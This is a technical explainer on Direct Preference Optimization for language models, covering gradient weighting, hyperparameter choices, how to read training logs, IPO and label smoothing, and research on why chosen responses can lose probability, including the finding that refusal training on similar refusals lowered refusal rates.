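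The unlikelihood baseline in the DPO paper raises ln π(chosen) and lowers ln π(rejected), with the second part multiplied by a coefficient α between 0 and 1. When α is 1, this is the DPO step without β or the gradient weight, so the reference model has no influence. The downward push doesn't weaken as the rejected response becomes less likely. If ten people split seven to three between two responses, the seven pushes would always outnumber the three, so the model would never settle at 70%.

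In the separate-logit example, 1,000 steps would move the two logits 1,000 further apart if the weight stayed fixed at 0.5, but only about 53 further apart with DPO's gradient weight. That still lowers the odds of the rejected response relative to the chosen one by a factor of about 10²³, so at β = 0.1 the weight slows the separation but doesn't stop it.

Rafailov and colleagues found that the unlikelihood baseline produced mostly meaningless text on summarisation and dialogue. When asked to summarise a Reddit post, for example, the model wrote "girl" and then repeated "when" over and over. They attribute this to the baseline lowering the probability of rejected responses without limit, and see the failure as evidence that DPO's gradient weight matters. The baseline worked well enough on a simpler task, writing positive film reviews, that they included it in that comparison.

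The original unlikelihood method, from 2019, minimises −ln(1 − p) for each unwanted token. This pushes the token's logit by −p, so the push weakens as the token becomes less likely. In the DPO paper's version the push is −α(1 − p), which gets stronger as the token becomes less likely.

### Separating the two pushes

In a DPO step, one term of the gradient pushes up the probability of the chosen response and another pushes down the probability of the rejected one. Both terms change the same weights, so a change in either response's probability during ordinary training doesn't show which term caused it. Two studies separate the effects of the two terms.

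Ren trained a tiny model on random sequences from a 16-token vocabulary to predict each token from the one before it. When training only pushed token probabilities up, the model's predictions became flatter. When it also pushed probabilities down with equal strength, they became more sharply peaked. Ren summarizes this as "Positive gradients scatter, negative gradients unite." Pushes up spread probability over the many different tokens in the data, while each push down moves probability to the tokens that are already most likely. Because the data were random, the quality of the responses can't explain these results, but the experiment trained only the model's last layer.

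Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, studied complete DPO runs on Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B. They trained each model to the end and collected its responses to prompts not seen in training. Then they went back to saved checkpoints and computed the gradient of each half of the DPO loss. The inner product of that gradient with the gradient of an SFT loss on the final responses shows whether that half was moving the model towards those responses or away from them. The halves can be assessed separately because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. The estimates closely matched the actual effect of single steps.

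On prompts like those in the training data, the push up accounted for most of Pythia's movement towards its final responses, while the push down didn't clearly move it towards them. On prompts from a different dataset, the push up moved Pythia towards its final responses early in training and the push down moved it away, but later these effects reversed. Qwen showed a similar reversal.

A push away from the final responses could be either harmful or useful, because training doesn't necessarily end at the best responses. To test this, Wang and colleagues removed the push down early in training in one run and the push up late in training in another. Both changes lowered the win rate, so each push helped even while it opposed the overall direction. They interpret the opposing push as a restraint on the other one.

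Ordinary DPO gives equal multipliers to the push up on the preferred response and the push down on the rejected one throughout training, because both come from the derivative of a single margin. A variant that gradually shifts the balance, with more push up at the start and more push down at the end, had a higher win rate on AlpacaEval than ordinary DPO for every model tested, including Llama 3 8B. This suggests that equal multipliers are not always best for training, even though the derivation requires them.

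## Choosing the settings and reading the training logs

A developer has to choose β, the learning rate, the batch size (the number of pairs in each step) and how long to train. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 for most experiments and 0.5 for summarisation, with 64 pairs per step. They raised the learning rate steadily from zero to one millionth over the first 150 steps, which kept the steps small while RMSprop's running averages were still based on only a few batches. They hardly tuned β for summarisation, so their values are only a starting point.

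Later runs differ widely. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) trained models on several kinds of preference, one after another, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) trained small models to have known quirks. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough search. It ran DPO on five sizes of the open model Qwen3, testing 10 to 18 combinations of β and learning rate on each.

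| Source | β | Highest learning rate, in millionths | Pairs per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | 0.1 or 0.5 | 1 | 64 |
| *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* | 0.3 | 50 | 32 or 8 |
| *The Model Organism Lottery*, quirks added after other training | 0.05 | 2.5 to 25 | mostly 16 |
| Mahadik and colleagues, best overall results | 0.01 | 0.4 to 8 | 128 |

### How β decides when a pair stops pushing

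A larger β makes each pair's gradient larger early in training but also makes it shrink sooner. Suppose the chosen response's log-ratio is 20 higher than the rejected one's. With β = 0.1, the margin is 2 and the gradient weight is 0.12, so the pair still has some influence. With β = 0.5, the margin is 10 and the weight is about 0.00005, so the pair has almost no influence. The weight falls to 0.05 when the log-ratios differ by about 6 at β = 0.5, 29 at β = 0.1 and 294 at β = 0.01.

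These two effects lead papers to warn against a large β for opposite reasons. *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026) chose 0.1 because a larger value would hold the model too close to its starting style, which is an effect on where training ends. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) found 0.2 slightly better than the alternatives and warned that a larger value could make the updates too aggressive, which is an effect on the early steps. RMSprop and Adam, a similar optimiser, largely cancel a constant multiplier on the gradient, so with these optimisers β mainly affects where training ends.

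The best β also depends on the data. For a legal preference model based on Ministral-8B, *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports 70.1% accuracy at β = 0.01, 71.8% at 0.05, and the best result at 0.1. The model trained with 0.01 had lost some of its ability to follow instructions. On the Olmo 3 preference data, however, Mahadik and colleagues got their best overall results with 0.01 at every model size. That was the lowest value they tried, so a lower one might have done better. The number of passes through the data may partly explain the difference, because the legal model made three and the Qwen3 models only one. A small β lets a model drift further from the reference model, and extra passes give it more time to do so.

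### Learning rate, batch size and number of passes

DPO needs much lower learning rates than SFT. Mahadik and colleagues used 30 millionths for SFT, which is 4 to 75 times their best rates for DPO. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026), a report on a family of Hebrew models, used 0.5 millionths for DPO, falling to 0.05 by the end. If the rate is too high, the model can change a lot before the gradient weights have had time to fall. The legal model's gradients spiked on pairs about refusals at 50 millionths, but at 5 millionths it trained too slowly to reach a good result in three passes.

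Poorly chosen settings can lower a model's quality by more than DPO raises it. Mahadik and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 with different settings and rated the resulting models on the Elo scale, where a difference in points predicts how often one model beats another. The best and worst settings were 295 points apart, so the best model should win 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. DPO's improvement over the SFT model was 176 points, and the worst settings made the model worse than the SFT model.

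They scored every model on four chat tests, in which an AI judge compares answers, and seven other tests of skills such as mathematics, science and following exact instructions. The table shows the best learning rate for each group, in millionths.

| Qwen3 size (parameters) | All 11 tests | Chat tests | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 1.7 billion | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 billion | 2 | 0.4 | 2 |
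| 8 billion | 1 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 14 billion | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4 |

Larger models generally did best overall with lower learning rates, but on the 8-billion-parameter model, the best rate for chat was a tenth of the best rate for the other tests. Settings also transferred badly between sizes. The best shared setting for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was the worst of the nine compared on the 4-billion-parameter model.

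Changing the preference data had just as large an effect. On UltraFeedback, the 4-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter models did best with a learning rate of 4 millionths and a β of 0.04, the highest values in the shared grid. For the two largest models, the best of the nine settings on each dataset was the worst on the other. These two models trained for only 469 steps on UltraFeedback, compared with about 2,030 on the Olmo 3 data, so the higher learning rate may have partly made up for the shorter run. Each setting had only one run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

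Comparing several short runs on the actual model and data is a way to choose settings with less compute. After 30% of training, the ranking of the settings resembled the final ranking, with correlations from 0.63 for the largest model to 0.90 for the 1.7-billion-parameter one. Comparing the runs earlier can be misleading, since on UltraFeedback the correlation for the 1.7-billion-parameter model's chat scores was only 0.08 after about 20% of training, then 0.72 after 30%.

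The number of steps in a run is the number of pairs divided by the batch size, times the number of passes, so a larger batch means fewer steps. A larger batch also averages out more of the disagreement between pairs, but at the same learning rate, doubling the batch roughly halves how far the model can move in one pass. Memory needn't limit the batch size. Mahadik and colleagues put one pair at a time on each of eight processors and added up the gradients from 16 rounds before taking a step, for 128 pairs per step. *Apertus 1.5* tested different batch sizes, learning rates and values of β.

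One pass through the data is common. *Dicta-LM 3.0* used one pass for its ordinary chat models and 30 steps, or 4,320 pairs, for its reasoning models. The legal model did best with three passes, and a fourth lowered its accuracy on held-out data by 0.5 points. In the 2023 experiments, the dialogue model's win rate dipped slightly late in training. Rafailov and colleagues asked whether this was over-optimisation, in which a model keeps improving on its training objective while its answers get worse.

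### When one response always wins

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argue in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that β can stop limiting drift altogether. If response A beats response B in every recorded comparison, the Bradley-Terry model can match that 100% win rate only with an infinite difference in reward. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, from 0.0067 at a margin of 5 to 0.00005 at a margin of 10. At the ideal minimum, the model gives B a probability of zero, whatever β is.

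This can happen even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer response A to response B, there is a 51% chance that three randomly chosen people will all pick A. Most preference datasets contain only one record per pair, so the recorded winner has won every time. DPO leaves out the reward model, so it loses some protection that RLHF gets when developers regularise that model to keep its scores finite.

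Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), gives the log-ratios a finite target:

IPO loss = (log-ratio of chosen − log-ratio of rejected − 1 ÷ (2β))²

With β = 0.1 the target difference is 5. The DPO loss continues to fall beyond that point, but the IPO loss rises steeply.

| Difference between log-ratios | DPO loss | IPO loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 25 |
| 5 | 0.474 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.127 | 225 |
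| 100 | 0.00005 | 9,025 |

Suppose there are only two responses, the reference model gives each a probability of one half, and A always wins. DPO's optimum gives A a probability of 1 for any β. IPO's optimum gives A a probability of 0.99 with β = 0.1 and 0.62 with β = 1, so β does control how far the policy moves from the reference model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also trained small policies with three possible responses for 18,000 steps. When one response beat both others, DPO ended up choosing it every time, whichever β they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference model when β was large.

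One remedy is to stop early, as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues themselves mention, because the margin becomes infinite only after infinitely long training. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, trained GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs for 1,000 passes. On average, the chosen response's log-probability was 11.7 higher than the rejected one's after the first pass, 54.0 higher after 100 and 128.6 higher after 1,000. The gap was still growing, but ordinary runs stop after one to three passes. Mahadik and colleagues' good results with β = 0.01 suggest that the length of the run can do much to limit drift, because at that value a pair's gradient weight is still 0.27 when the log-ratios differ by 100.

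Early stopping affects some pairs more than others, however. Sasaki and Sato measured the gradient weight of 1,000 pairs, summed over training. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the top tenth of pairs accounted for 12% of the total after one pass and 52% after three. Additional passes therefore mostly train the model on the hardest pairs, some of which may be mislabelled.

Another reply is to soften the labels, by treating each one as if it had a small chance ε of being wrong:

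loss = −(1 − ε) × ln σ(margin) − ε × ln σ(−margin)

With ε = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the model predicts a 90% preference for the chosen response, which corresponds to a margin of 2.2. At that margin, the log-ratios differ by 22 with β = 0.1 and by 4.4 with β = 0.5, so β regains its influence without any other change to the method. The drawback is that the same ε applies to every label, whether certain or doubtful.

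IPO has a similar weakness. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that IPO's target margin is 0.5 for every pair, which is too large for near-ties and too small for clear differences. This applies when each pair has only one record. If ten people judge the same pair and split seven to three, seven records have a target of 0.5 and three have a target of −0.5, so the IPO loss is lowest at the average, a margin of 0.2.

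Other losses also stop increasing the margin once it reaches a set value. One is the loss of SLiC, an earlier method that *Generalized Preference Optimization* places in the same family as DPO and IPO. SLiC's loss is zero at and above the set margin, so it doesn't reduce a margin that has grown larger.

None of these losses fully restores the KL penalty. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) credits IPO's squared loss with keeping the policy near the reference model. But *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that IPO controls only the ratio between the two responses, so both can lose a lot of probability to other responses while the ratio stays at its target. This is correct, and it also applies to softened labels, which act only on the margin too.

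There is little evidence for choosing among these remedies. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues left language models to future work, and Mahadik and colleagues kept the standard loss with unsoftened labels throughout. Lambert argues that the choice among DPO and its variants matters far less than the starting model and the data. For a single pass over a large dataset, ordinary DPO with regular checks is a reasonable default. A finite target is easier to justify when the dataset is small and training repeats it many times.

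### What the logged numbers mean

Training programs usually log averages over the pairs in each batch. The table gives the values for the single pair from the earlier worked example, with β = 0.1.

| Logged quantity | First step | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| Margin | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Share of pairs with a positive margin | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Implicit reward of chosen response | 0 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
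| Implicit reward of rejected response | 0 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Log-probability of chosen response | −42 | −41 | −45 |
| Log-probability of rejected response | −38 | −43 | −47 |

Only the last four rows distinguish version 1 from version 2, in which the chosen response lost probability. The share of positive margins is expected to be 0% at the first step, because every margin is exactly zero. Many programs call this share "accuracy", although it doesn't measure the accuracy of any answers.

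The implicit rewards show change more clearly than the raw log-probabilities, which also vary with the length of the responses in each batch. But the rewards are scaled by β, so comparing margins between runs with different values of β requires dividing each margin by its β. A margin of 0.6 means a log-ratio difference of 6 with β = 0.1 and 60 with β = 0.01.

The average margin can also hide pairs with negative margins. If one pair has a margin of 3 and another has a margin of −1, the average margin is 1, which looks good, but the average loss is 0.681, barely below its starting value. The problem would show up in the share of positive margins, which is only 50%.

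### Patterns in the logs

Each pattern below has several possible causes, so the last column gives a check to make before changing the settings.

| Pattern | Likely causes | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Loss stays near 0.69 after warm-up | Learning rate too low, near-identical responses, or inconsistent labels | Read 50 pairs, then try a rate two or three times higher |
| Loss drops close to zero within a few dozen steps | Length or formatting reveals the label, or the learning rate is too high | See how well length alone predicts the label, then compare sampled answers with the SFT model's |
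| Training loss drops sharply at the start of each new pass | The model is memorising pairs | Compare checkpoints from the end of each pass and consider stopping after the first |
| Training loss falls while held-out loss rises | Overfitting, often with a few confident mistakes | Look at the held-out pairs with the most negative margins, then test an earlier checkpoint |
| Average margin rises but the share of positive margins doesn't | A few pairs account for most of the growth | Plot all the margins and check for very long responses |
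| Margin rises while both rewards fall | Both responses are losing probability | Sample answers at once, then try a lower learning rate or an earlier checkpoint |
| Loss or gradient size spikes | Learning rate too high, or unusual pairs in the batch | Read that batch, then lower the rate |
| Margins grow but sampled answers hardly change | The pairs are unlike anything the model writes | Add pairs sampled from the model itself |
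| All the logs look normal but the answers get worse | Swapped labels, or preferences that don't match the goal | Read the chosen and rejected responses side by side |

If a conversion error swaps the chosen and rejected columns, the model learns to prefer the worse responses. The error is easy to miss because the program computes every margin from the swapped labels, so the loss and margins look the same as they would in a successful run.

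### Why a positive margin is weak evidence

By the end of a run, nearly all the training pairs may have positive margins. A margin of 0.001 counts as positive just as a margin of 5 does, and even a large margin shows only that the chosen response's probability has risen relative to the rejected one's since training began. The model may still assign the rejected response a higher probability.

During the first pass, the share of positive margins is close to a test on new data, because the program logs each pair before the model has trained on it. From the second pass on, the model has already seen every pair, so the share can rise just because the model has memorised them.

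Mahadik and colleagues tested whether this share could help choose a learning rate. For each β, they ranked the learning rates by training share and by average score on all 11 tests, then compared the two rankings. The correlation was 0.95 and 1.00 for the two smallest models, but −0.23, −0.40 and 0.11 for the three largest. Each comparison covered only a few learning rates, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the share was not a dependable guide for the larger models.

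Held-out pairs can reveal memorising if no prompt appears in both the training and test sets. In their film-review experiment, Rafailov and colleagues made six pairs from four completions of each prompt, so splitting those pairs at random would have put the same completions in both sets. But held-out pairs from the same dataset contain the same length and formatting clues as the training pairs, so a model that has learned only those clues will also do well on them.

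Held-out loss was also a poor guide for choosing settings. Mahadik and colleagues computed it on 1,300 pairs and picked the setting with the lowest loss for each model. On a scale where 0 is the best available setting and 1 is the worst, these choices averaged 0.53 over all 11 tests. For the smallest model, the setting with the lowest loss was the worst one for chat. This is partly because the loss depends directly on β, but it was still unreliable when comparing only runs with the same β.

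The program computes the loss on existing pairs of answers without generating any text, so a low loss does not show what the model will write. Developers therefore need to sample answers during the run, using the same sampling settings and the same prompts from outside the training data each time. Comparing each checkpoint's answers with the SFT model's, with the model names hidden, makes it easier to spot repetition, growing length, needless refusals or lost facts before they show up in a win rate.

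## Why the chosen response can lose probability

DPO can teach a model to favour the chosen responses over the rejected ones while making both less probable. Sasaki and Sato (2026) published figures for one such run, described earlier, in which GPT-2 Medium went through the same 100 pairs 1,000 times.

| After pass | Average log-probability, chosen | Average log-probability, rejected |
|---|---|---|
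| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 |

The gap widened because the log probabilities of the rejected responses fell faster than those of the chosen responses. The chosen responses' log probabilities fell by 61.1 on average, which makes a typical chosen response about 3 × 10²⁶ times less probable.

The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to 1, so other responses must have gained the probability that these lost. The amount was tiny, since a log-probability of −247 is a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁷. The changes at individual positions are much larger. If a chosen response has 100 tokens, a fall of 61 in its log-probability means that a typical token lost about 46% of its probability given the preceding text. Other tokens at the same position gained that probability, but the log doesn't record which ones.

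*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement and defines it as a drop in the average log-probability of the chosen responses over training, even though the loss has also fallen. The paper calls the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

The DPO loss can decrease even when the chosen response loses probability, because the loss depends only on the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' log-ratios. *Rethinking DPO* illustrates this with a reference model that gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. With β = 0.1, doubling the chosen response's probability to 0.8 lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.659. Halving it to 0.2 while reducing the rejected response's probability to 0.0001 lowers the loss to 0.430.

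In this example, the chosen response's log-ratio can't exceed 0.92, because its probability can't exceed 1, but the rejected response's log-ratio can fall without limit. The upper limit matters mostly for short answers. It doesn't explain the GPT-2 run, where the chosen response starts at a log-probability of −247 and has plenty of room to rise. The loss itself doesn't push the chosen response's probability down either, because the gradient always includes a term that pushes it up. Something about how a training step changes the model must counteract that term.

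### When the model represents both responses alike

At each position, the network condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. Each token in the vocabulary has an output vector of the same length, and the token's logit is the inner product of its output vector and the hidden state. Training can change a logit by moving the token's output vector, or by changing earlier layers to move the hidden state. Moving the hidden state changes the logits of all tokens.

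Suppose a user asks the model whether it agrees with a harmful statement, and the chosen response is "No" while the rejected response is "Never". The vocabulary has three tokens, and the hidden state is (2, 1).

| Token | Output vector | Logit at the start | Change in logit per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | (1, 0) | 2 | −0.5 |
| Never | (1.5, −1) | 2 | −1.75 |
| Yes | (−1, 0.5) | −1.5 | +1 |

The quickest way to raise No's logit relative to Never's is to move the hidden state along No's output vector minus Never's, which is (−0.5, 1). Suppose that each of three steps adds this vector to the hidden state and leaves the output vectors alone. (In real DPO the steps would shrink as the margin grew.)

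| | No | Never | Yes | No ÷ Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 1 |
| After step 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 3.5 |
| After step 2 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 12 |
| After step 3 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 43 |

The probability of "No" relative to "Never" rises at every step, as intended, but the model ends up answering "Yes". The output vectors of "No" and "Never" point in similar directions. Their inner product is 1.5, which is larger than the "No" vector's squared length of 1, so moving away from "Never" lowers the logit of "No" too. "No" still gains probability in the first step because "Never" starts with half of the probability and loses most of it. By the third step "Never" has almost none left, so nearly all of the probability that "Yes" gains comes from "No".

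Razin and colleagues prove that, when each response is a single token, two quantities drive the fall in the chosen response's probability. One is the inner product of the chosen and rejected tokens' output vectors. The other is how closely the remaining tokens' output vectors align with the difference between those two vectors, with more probable tokens counting for more. The tokens whose vectors align best with the difference gain the most probability.

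This helps explain how an answer with the opposite meaning can gain the most probability. Output vectors partly encode meaning, and subtracting Never's vector from No's removes much of what they share. The direction that remains may have little to do with saying no. In the example, the part of (−0.5, 1) at right angles to No's vector has length 1, while the part along it has length 0.5. Razin and colleagues found the same imbalance for every model and pair of tokens they measured.

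The example keeps the output vectors fixed, which leaves out an opposing effect. If they could also move, the vector for No would move towards the hidden state and the vector for Never would move away from it. At the same step size, this would add 5 to No's logit in the first step, far more than the 0.5 it loses. Razin and colleagues prove that if only the output vectors move, the chosen token never loses probability, as in the earlier model with a separate logit for each response. The chosen token can therefore lose probability only if the earlier layers move the hidden state enough to outweigh this effect, and experiments are needed to show whether they do.

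### Tests with one-word answers

Razin and colleagues tested this on three models, using prompts that present a statement and ask whether the model would say it. They ran SFT for one pass over 1,000 such prompts, each with a one-token answer. Then they ran 100 steps of DPO on one prompt, with one token as the chosen response and another as the rejected. They repeated this on ten random prompts for each pair of tokens and kept only the runs in which the loss fell at every step.

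| Model | Preference | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
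| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

Each row gives the token's largest fall in probability between any two steps, so the token may have gained probability before the fall, as "No" did in the example, or regained some afterward.

The size of the fall in the chosen response's probability is a poor measure of the harm. Llama-3-8B's "Yes" lost almost all its probability, but to the same word with different capitalization or a leading space. Gemma-2B's "No" lost much less, but some of that probability went to "yes", the opposite answer.

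These tests also show that several suspected causes aren't necessary. Other researchers had blamed long responses, large datasets or models too small to fit the data, but the chosen token lost probability even when an 8-billion-parameter model had to learn only one token for one prompt. Others had blamed the SFT phase, but the same thing happened in models that had not been through SFT. Replacing the DPO loss with IPO gave similar results.

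Near-synonyms such as "Sure" and "Yes" are an extreme case. Most preference pairs contain whole paragraphs that differ in many ways, so comparing two output vectors is not enough to measure their similarity.

### The CHES score

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. ("Embedding" is another word for a list of numbers that represents text.) Let C be the sum of the hidden states at every position of the chosen response and R the corresponding sum for the rejected response. Then

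CHES score = C·R − C·C

The hidden state at each position is the one the model uses to predict the next token of the response. A higher score means that the two responses are more similar and that the probability of the chosen one is likely to fall further.

Suppose C is (2, 1), so C·C is 5. If R is (4, 2), then C·R is 10 and the score, C·R − C·C, is 5. If R is (−1, 2), then C·R is 0 and the score is −5. The chosen response should do worse in the first pair, because the rejected response's hidden states point in the same direction as its own.

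The score makes the same comparison as the earlier formula u·u − u·d, but with hidden states instead of gradients. This takes much less computation, because hidden states come from a single run through the network and have thousands of entries instead of billions.

The score is an approximation. The full formula multiplies the inner product of each pair of hidden states by a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's predictions. Razin and colleagues found that, on average, more than 69% of these coefficients were positive, and they set every coefficient to 1. Their derivation also treats each hidden state as a free parameter, whereas in a real network the same weights produce all the hidden states.

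To test whether the score still works, they ranked pairs from UltraFeedback by CHES score and took five groups of 512, from the lowest scores to the highest. They then trained a fresh copy of each model on each group for one pass with DPO. The chosen responses did worse as the group's score rose, going from a gain in probability in the lowest group to a large loss in the highest.

Two simpler measures of similarity failed this test. One counted the edits needed to turn one response into the other, and the other compared only the last hidden states. In groups based on either measure, the chosen responses nearly always gained probability, and the few decreases were small.

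Length may account for some of the CHES score's success. Nearly all pairs of hidden states have a positive inner product (over 99% for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback), so each extra token in the rejected response tends to raise the score. In the highest-scoring preference pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one. Razin and colleagues didn't compare the score with length alone, so their results don't show how much of its success comes from length. They also define a version that averages the hidden states instead of summing them.

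Sasaki and Sato's 2026 measurements also suggest that the chosen and rejected responses have similar gradients, which nearly cancel on most weights when DPO subtracts one from the other. For a representative pair in Llama 3 8B Instruct, 16% of the entries in the chosen response's gradient were close to zero, compared with 93% after the subtraction. Some of this increase may come from β, which scales down every entry in the DPO gradient.

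Training on other pairs in the dataset can lower the chosen response's probability further. Suppose the chosen answer to one prompt is "Yes", and the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.10 and "Maybe" 0.02 on that prompt. For a second prompt, "Sure" is the chosen answer and "Maybe" the rejected one. If the two prompts have similar hidden states, a step on the second makes "Sure" more likely on both, and "Yes" loses a little probability to "Sure" on the first. The effect is stronger if "Yes" is the rejected answer to the second prompt. Kim and colleagues saw this kind of interference when they tracked responses with related meanings.

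### Training a model to refuse

Razin and colleagues then trained two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to refuse unsafe requests. They took 435 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals, and used 85% of them for training. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. They preferred refusals to non-refusals and used a reward model to choose between two responses of the same kind.

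After training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out test prompts. Training a model to be more helpful often makes it less safe, but none of this data rewarded helpfulness.

This probably happened because both models already refused most of these requests. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so training favored one refusal over a very similar one, as with "No" and "Never". The chosen refusals lost probability, and some of it went to answers that complied with the requests.

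To check this, the researchers trained each model separately on the pairs with two refusals and on the pairs with two non-refusals. The refusal rate dropped in both cases. The drop is less surprising for the non-refusal pairs, because they directly raise the probability of a harmful answer. It is hard to explain for the refusal pairs without displacement, since every chosen response is a refusal.

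They also trained on pairs of one refusal and one non-refusal, both written by other models and labelled by people. The chosen refusals gained probability and the refusal rate didn't drop. The responses in these pairs were less alike than those in the original data, so this fits the explanation, but they also came from different sources. Removing the most similar pairs from the original data also prevented the drop in refusals.

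The chosen responses lost probability here even though the data was on-policy, with the models writing their own responses as in the original DPO recipe. Sampling both responses from the same model may even increase this risk, because a model that nearly always refuses will usually produce two refusals.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland start from the downward push on the rejected response. As shown earlier, this push raises the logits of the other tokens in proportion to their probabilities.

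The table shows the effect of one unit of this push on four tokens, A to D. In the last row, the rejected token is A instead of D.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Push on the logit if D is rejected | +0.60 | +0.30 | +0.09 | −0.99 |
| Probability after one push on D | 0.683 | 0.253 | 0.062 | 0.002 |
| Probability after three pushes on D | 0.864 | 0.116 | 0.020 | 0.0001 |
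| Probability after one push on A instead | 0.439 | 0.442 | 0.108 | 0.011 |

The first push lowers D's probability by only 0.008 but raises A's by 0.083. Nearly all of A's gain comes from B and C, which were not rejected. Their logits rise, but A's rises more, and probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. After three pushes, C has lost more than three-quarters of its probability. Rejecting A instead lowers its probability and raises those of B, C and D.

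Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. For a simple classifier with a softmax output, they prove that the rejected output always loses probability and that the most likely of the other outputs always gains. The effect is stronger when the rejected output is unlikely and when the model concentrates its probability on a few outputs. Both conditions are common in off-policy DPO, because the model being trained would rarely produce the responses in the data.

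They tested for the effect in Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and in two small Qwen1.5 models. They trained the models on 5,000 pairs from either Anthropic's HH-RLHF data or UltraFeedback. During training, they measured the probabilities of many kinds of response to 500 of the prompts.

All the tracked responses, including the chosen ones, became less likely during DPO, but at different speeds. The chosen response lost probability more slowly than ChatGPT's rewordings of it, while the rejected response lost probability faster than its own rewordings. Rewordings of the chosen response also lost probability more slowly than rewordings of the rejected one. The models were still learning the preference and extending it to similar text.

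To find which tokens were gaining probability, the researchers took the model's most likely next token at each position in a chosen response, whether or not it matched the response. The log-probabilities of these tokens summed to −113 before DPO and −63 after eight passes. For a 100-token response, the top token's typical probability would have risen from 0.32 to 0.53. The chosen responses had gained less in the SFT phase, when their log-probability rose from −130 to −90.

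The most likely tokens at each position don't necessarily form a good response, or even a coherent one, because the model predicts each token from the preceding text of the chosen response. Ren and Sutherland suggest that such concentrated predictions could explain why some models repeat the same phrases after DPO. Their runs were longer than the one to three passes most developers use, so the effect would probably be smaller in an ordinary run.

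A second experiment supports their explanation. They ran SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones were no longer unlikely. During DPO, the most likely tokens then gained probability more slowly, and the other responses lost it more slowly.

Lowering a response's probability isn't always harmful. Ren and Sutherland point out that methods for removing knowledge from a model depend on it, and that PPO's loss avoids large decreases for outputs that are already unlikely. DPO's loss doesn't prevent such decreases, although the low learning rates used with DPO limit the damage.

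### How the two accounts fit together

The squeezing effect alone can't explain why the chosen response falls. Suppose C in the table is the chosen token and D the rejected one, at the same position. The upward push on C and the downward push on D add up to +1 on C, −1 on D and 0 on A and B. C's probability then rises from 0.09 to 0.21, and A's falls from 0.60 to 0.52. Razin and colleagues base this objection on their proof that the chosen token can't lose probability when the hidden state is fixed.

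As in the example about freezing rice, the cancellation is exact only while the two responses share the same preceding text. After they diverge, nothing cancels the downward push on the rejected response, so that push can squeeze probability towards the most likely tokens. It also affects the chosen response, because the model uses the same weights for both. The size of this effect depends on how similar the model's representations of the two responses are. This similarity is K in Ren and Sutherland's three-factor formula, and the CHES score estimates it.

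The two explanations therefore describe different parts of one process. Similarity determines how much the downward push on the rejected response also lowers the chosen one, and squeezing describes where much of the probability goes. Ren and Sutherland say that most of Razin and colleagues' conclusions agree with theirs. They don't think the disagreement about squeezing is a contradiction, but they leave it to later work.

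The one-word tests support the similarity explanation over squeezing. Squeezing moves probability to the most likely output other than the rejected one. In OLMo-1B that output was "No", the chosen token, which had a probability of up to 0.85, so squeezing by itself should have made it more likely. Instead, its probability fell to 0.01, while that of "Yes" rose, although "Yes" can't have been above 0.15 when "No" was at its peak. The movement of the hidden state can explain this, as in the worked example.

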